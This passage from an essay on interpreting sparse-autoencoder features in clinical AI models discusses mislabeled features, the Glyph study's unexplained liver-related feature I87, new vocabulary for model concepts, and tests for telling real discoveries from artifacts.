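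Feature 6730 is more troubling because its label sounds plausible. In the main results it appears as "COPD exacerbation", a flare-up of chronic lung disease, and Mu and Chen count it among the clinically plausible causes of a high risk score. Their appendix describes it as worsening or new symptoms, with an example passage that mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage. The passage resembles the standard list of warning signs that surgical patients take home, so the feature may well be boilerplate. It was probably matched to the lung disease code and a second code, for a muscle disease, because both contain the word "exacerbation".

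The pipeline makes such mistakes likely. The prompt requires five formal medical terms for every feature, taken from nearby medical text if the feature responds to formatting. A feature for list markers can therefore be labeled with a diagnosis code. The labeler also judged 71% to 80% of features to be related to mortality, too many for the category to be very informative. The three runs agreed well (a kappa of 0.75 to 0.81 for artifacts), but all used the same model, which can repeat its own errors.

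Artifacts can also be meaningful. A note with many privacy placeholders may come from a long stay with many doctors, and such patients are probably sicker. Mu and Chen acknowledge that artifact features may carry valid clinical information, or information linked to demographics, and want experts to review the list before anyone uses it in a hospital. They also tested their models only on records from a single institution, so it is unclear whether removing these features helps where the paperwork is different.

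### Unknown to the researcher or unknown to everyone

Peng and colleagues recommend SAEs for finding unknown concepts rather than known ones. A familiar concept can still count as unknown in their sense if researchers don't know how it relates to what they are studying. For example, a researcher may know what surprise is without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

*Glyph* mostly makes discoveries of this modest kind. Its SAEs produced 4,285 features, which it tested against 141 diseases that might appear one to four years after the scan. That makes 604,185 pairs, so it accepted an association only if $p$ was below

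$$\frac{0.05}{604{,}185} \approx 8.28 \times 10^{-8}$$

This left 4,463 associations, involving 397 features. About 69% of them held up in other patients from the same site, and 74% at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 55% of the associations from scans and reports held up. Adding ten features to markers from the medical literature raised the AUROC for one type of heart failure from 0.824 to 0.854. Most of the newly useful features represented familiar conditions, such as an enlarged spleen or too much urea in the blood. A cardiologist would learn something from the link to heart failure but would not need a new concept to understand it.

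Other features correspond to findings that doctors would recognize but don't write down. Nearly half of *Glyph*'s risk-linked image features had no consistent counterpart in the radiology reports. One of them, I76, predicted sepsis. On the scans, the researchers saw loops of bowel badly distended with fluid, and earlier studies had linked bowel obstruction to infection. Any comparison with reports would have counted I76 as unmatched, much as Simon and Zou's protein feature had seemed wrong until they checked a second database.

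For the same reason, a mismatch with official categories is weak evidence of novelty. *Probing Clinical Concepts in an EHR Foundation Model via Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a model of hospital records learned clinical categories distinct from the International Classification of Diseases. Doctors' working concepts also differ from that classification, so the model's categories could be closer to those concepts than the official ones are, or further from them.

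Peng and colleagues offer a good way to check a discovery that people can describe. Once a feature has led researchers to a concept, they can annotate the data for that concept directly and stop using the feature. For I76, radiologists would mark distended bowel on a set of scans, and researchers would test whether the marks predict sepsis. The test works even if the feature is unreliable and its label is slightly off, because it no longer depends on either. A badly wrong label would fail the test, but researchers would still not know the real concept.

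Their check needs a description that an annotator can apply, and *Glyph* reports at least one feature without one. Feature I87 comes from Merlin, the CT model that Haque and colleagues also studied, and *Glyph* calls it an "uncharacterized hepatobiliary pattern", meaning one related to the liver and bile ducts. I87 was associated with 96 of the 141 diseases, more than any other feature, and 91 of those associations held up in other patients from the same site. It is most common in patients whose gallbladder has been removed, but gallbladder removal doesn't account for its predictions.

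A feature linked to nearly everything may simply mark very ill patients. To test this, *Glyph* adjusted each association for age, sex, race, weight relative to height, alcohol, smoking, and the ten most closely associated features from the other types of data. The method predicts the feature and the disease from these factors, then tests whether the unexplained part of one predicts the unexplained part of the other. Fluid in the abdomen lost 79% of its associations after this adjustment, since liver disease causes both the fluid and many of the later problems. I87 kept 52 of its 96 associations (54%), compared with 27% across all associations. *Glyph* raises the possibility that Merlin has found an imaging sign that medicine hasn't recognized.

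The evidence is suggestive, but other explanations remain. The six fixed factors don't include whether the patient was in the hospital at the time of the scan. If hospitals everywhere scan sicker patients differently, for instance with their arms at their sides, an image feature could pick that up, and the pattern would repeat at every site. *Glyph* also acknowledges that its adjustments are sensitive to the chosen threshold for excluding factors, and that some associations may reflect disease that was already present but not yet coded.

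### New words for a model's concepts

If I87 is real, radiologists may need a new word for it. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* that people and models divide up the world differently, and that people need new words for the models' concepts, even where those concepts seem to match their own. For example, a neuron in an early language model tracked whether text was positive or negative, and researchers called it the sentiment neuron. Hewitt and colleagues would call its concept "sentiment$_M$", with M for machine, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

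This would be useful for many of the features discussed so far. A nurse who searches for "infection" and finds a feature with that name will assume that it covers sepsis. A name like "infection$_M$" would at least make the nurse wonder whether it does, though it wouldn't give the answer. Readers would soon ignore the subscript in a list of 10,000 terms that all had it.

Hewitt and colleagues also want the new words to be usable. A word should be general enough to be needed more than once, but not so general that it is uninformative, and it should refer to something the learner can grasp. They argue that long descriptions in ordinary language are not a good substitute, because nobody would want to describe a house each time instead of saying "house", and because short words can also combine into new ones. They taught a language model new words without changing its weights, including one that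 controls the length of its answers and one for what the model considers a good answer. This shows that a model can learn a word from people. Whether people can learn a model's concept is a harder question, and the best evidence on it comes from chess.

Schut, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts in AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its activations for directions that represent concepts and kept only the concepts that another AI could learn and that contained information absent from human games. For each one, they collected chess positions with AlphaZero's solutions. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried to solve such positions before and after a learning phase, and all four improved.

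So a person can apparently learn an unnamed concept from a model by studying examples. But if each player had been equally likely to get better or worse, all four would have improved by chance one time in 16. Players may also have improved by getting used to the kind of puzzle. Comparing them with a second group that studied solutions illustrating other concepts would show whether learning the concept made the difference. Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary.

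Teaching is also easier in chess than in medicine. The puzzle solutions come from a player stronger than any human, so a grandmaster gets a reliable answer at once. A radiologist learning to spot I87 would find out only whether her reading matches the model's, and would have to wait years to see whether the patient falls ill. The four players were also about as well prepared as people can be, so the result may not carry over to club players or general radiologists.

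### Labels that practitioners can't check

One reply to Hewitt and colleagues is that practitioners have little use for a word if they can't check whether it applies. If a report lists I87 as high and the radiologist sees nothing unusual on the scan, the radiologist can only believe it or ignore it. If a new scanner makes the feature active in everybody, no one reading the images will notice. By contrast, a doctor who feels a patient's cold hands can disagree with a report that rules out shock.

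Doctors do use some measurements that nobody can check by looking. For about a century they have relied on how fast red blood cells settle in a tube, which speeds up with inflammation but isn't specific to any one disease. They can trust the number because laboratories can repeat the test and doctors know that anemia and pregnancy also raise it. Doctors could come to trust a feature in the same way, even if radiologists never learned to see it. The hospital would have to keep the model and SAE fixed, find out what causes falsely high readings, and show that patients do better when doctors act on the feature. That much work makes sense only for features that are very unlikely to be mistakes.

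### Telling a discovery from a mislabeled feature

Researchers could first rule out the explanations that are easiest to test. They could retrain the SAE from different random initializations and see whether the feature reappears, since many features don't. They could then check whether its activation correlates with the scanner, hospital, ward or record format.

After that, a test modeled on the chess study would be worthwhile. Specialists would look at cases that activate the feature alongside cases that don't, then sort new cases and learn after each one whether they were right. *Glyph* recommends comparing a feature with its closest neighbors and with clinically similar patients who don't activate it, to separate what defines the feature from what only accompanies it. For I87, half of the inactive scans could come from patients without a gallbladder, so that specialists can't sort the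 scans correctly just by noticing that the organ is missing.

| What the specialists do | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Sort new cases well and name the pattern at once | A known concept with a wrong or missing label |
| Sort new cases well by noticing a drain, a scanner mark or a standard phrase | An artifact |
| Learn to sort new cases but have no name for the pattern | Possibly a new concept |
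| Never learn to sort them | Noise, several unrelated meanings, or a pattern that people can't see |

A specialist who guesses on 40 new cases, half of them active, would get 27 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a modest number of cases is enough to show that someone has learned something. As in a test of labels, the researchers should also include a few random directions for comparison.

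Even if specialists learned to sort the cases, that wouldn't show whether the pattern matters to patients. They would have to mark it, without the model's help, on scans from a hospital that played no part in the search, and researchers would have to test whether their marks predict disease. Peng and colleagues propose this check, which is now possible because the specialists have learned the concept. If the marks predict disease as well as the feature did, doctors have gained a sign they can use without the model. If the feature predicts disease and the marks don't, the specialists have probably learned something that only accompanies the real pattern.
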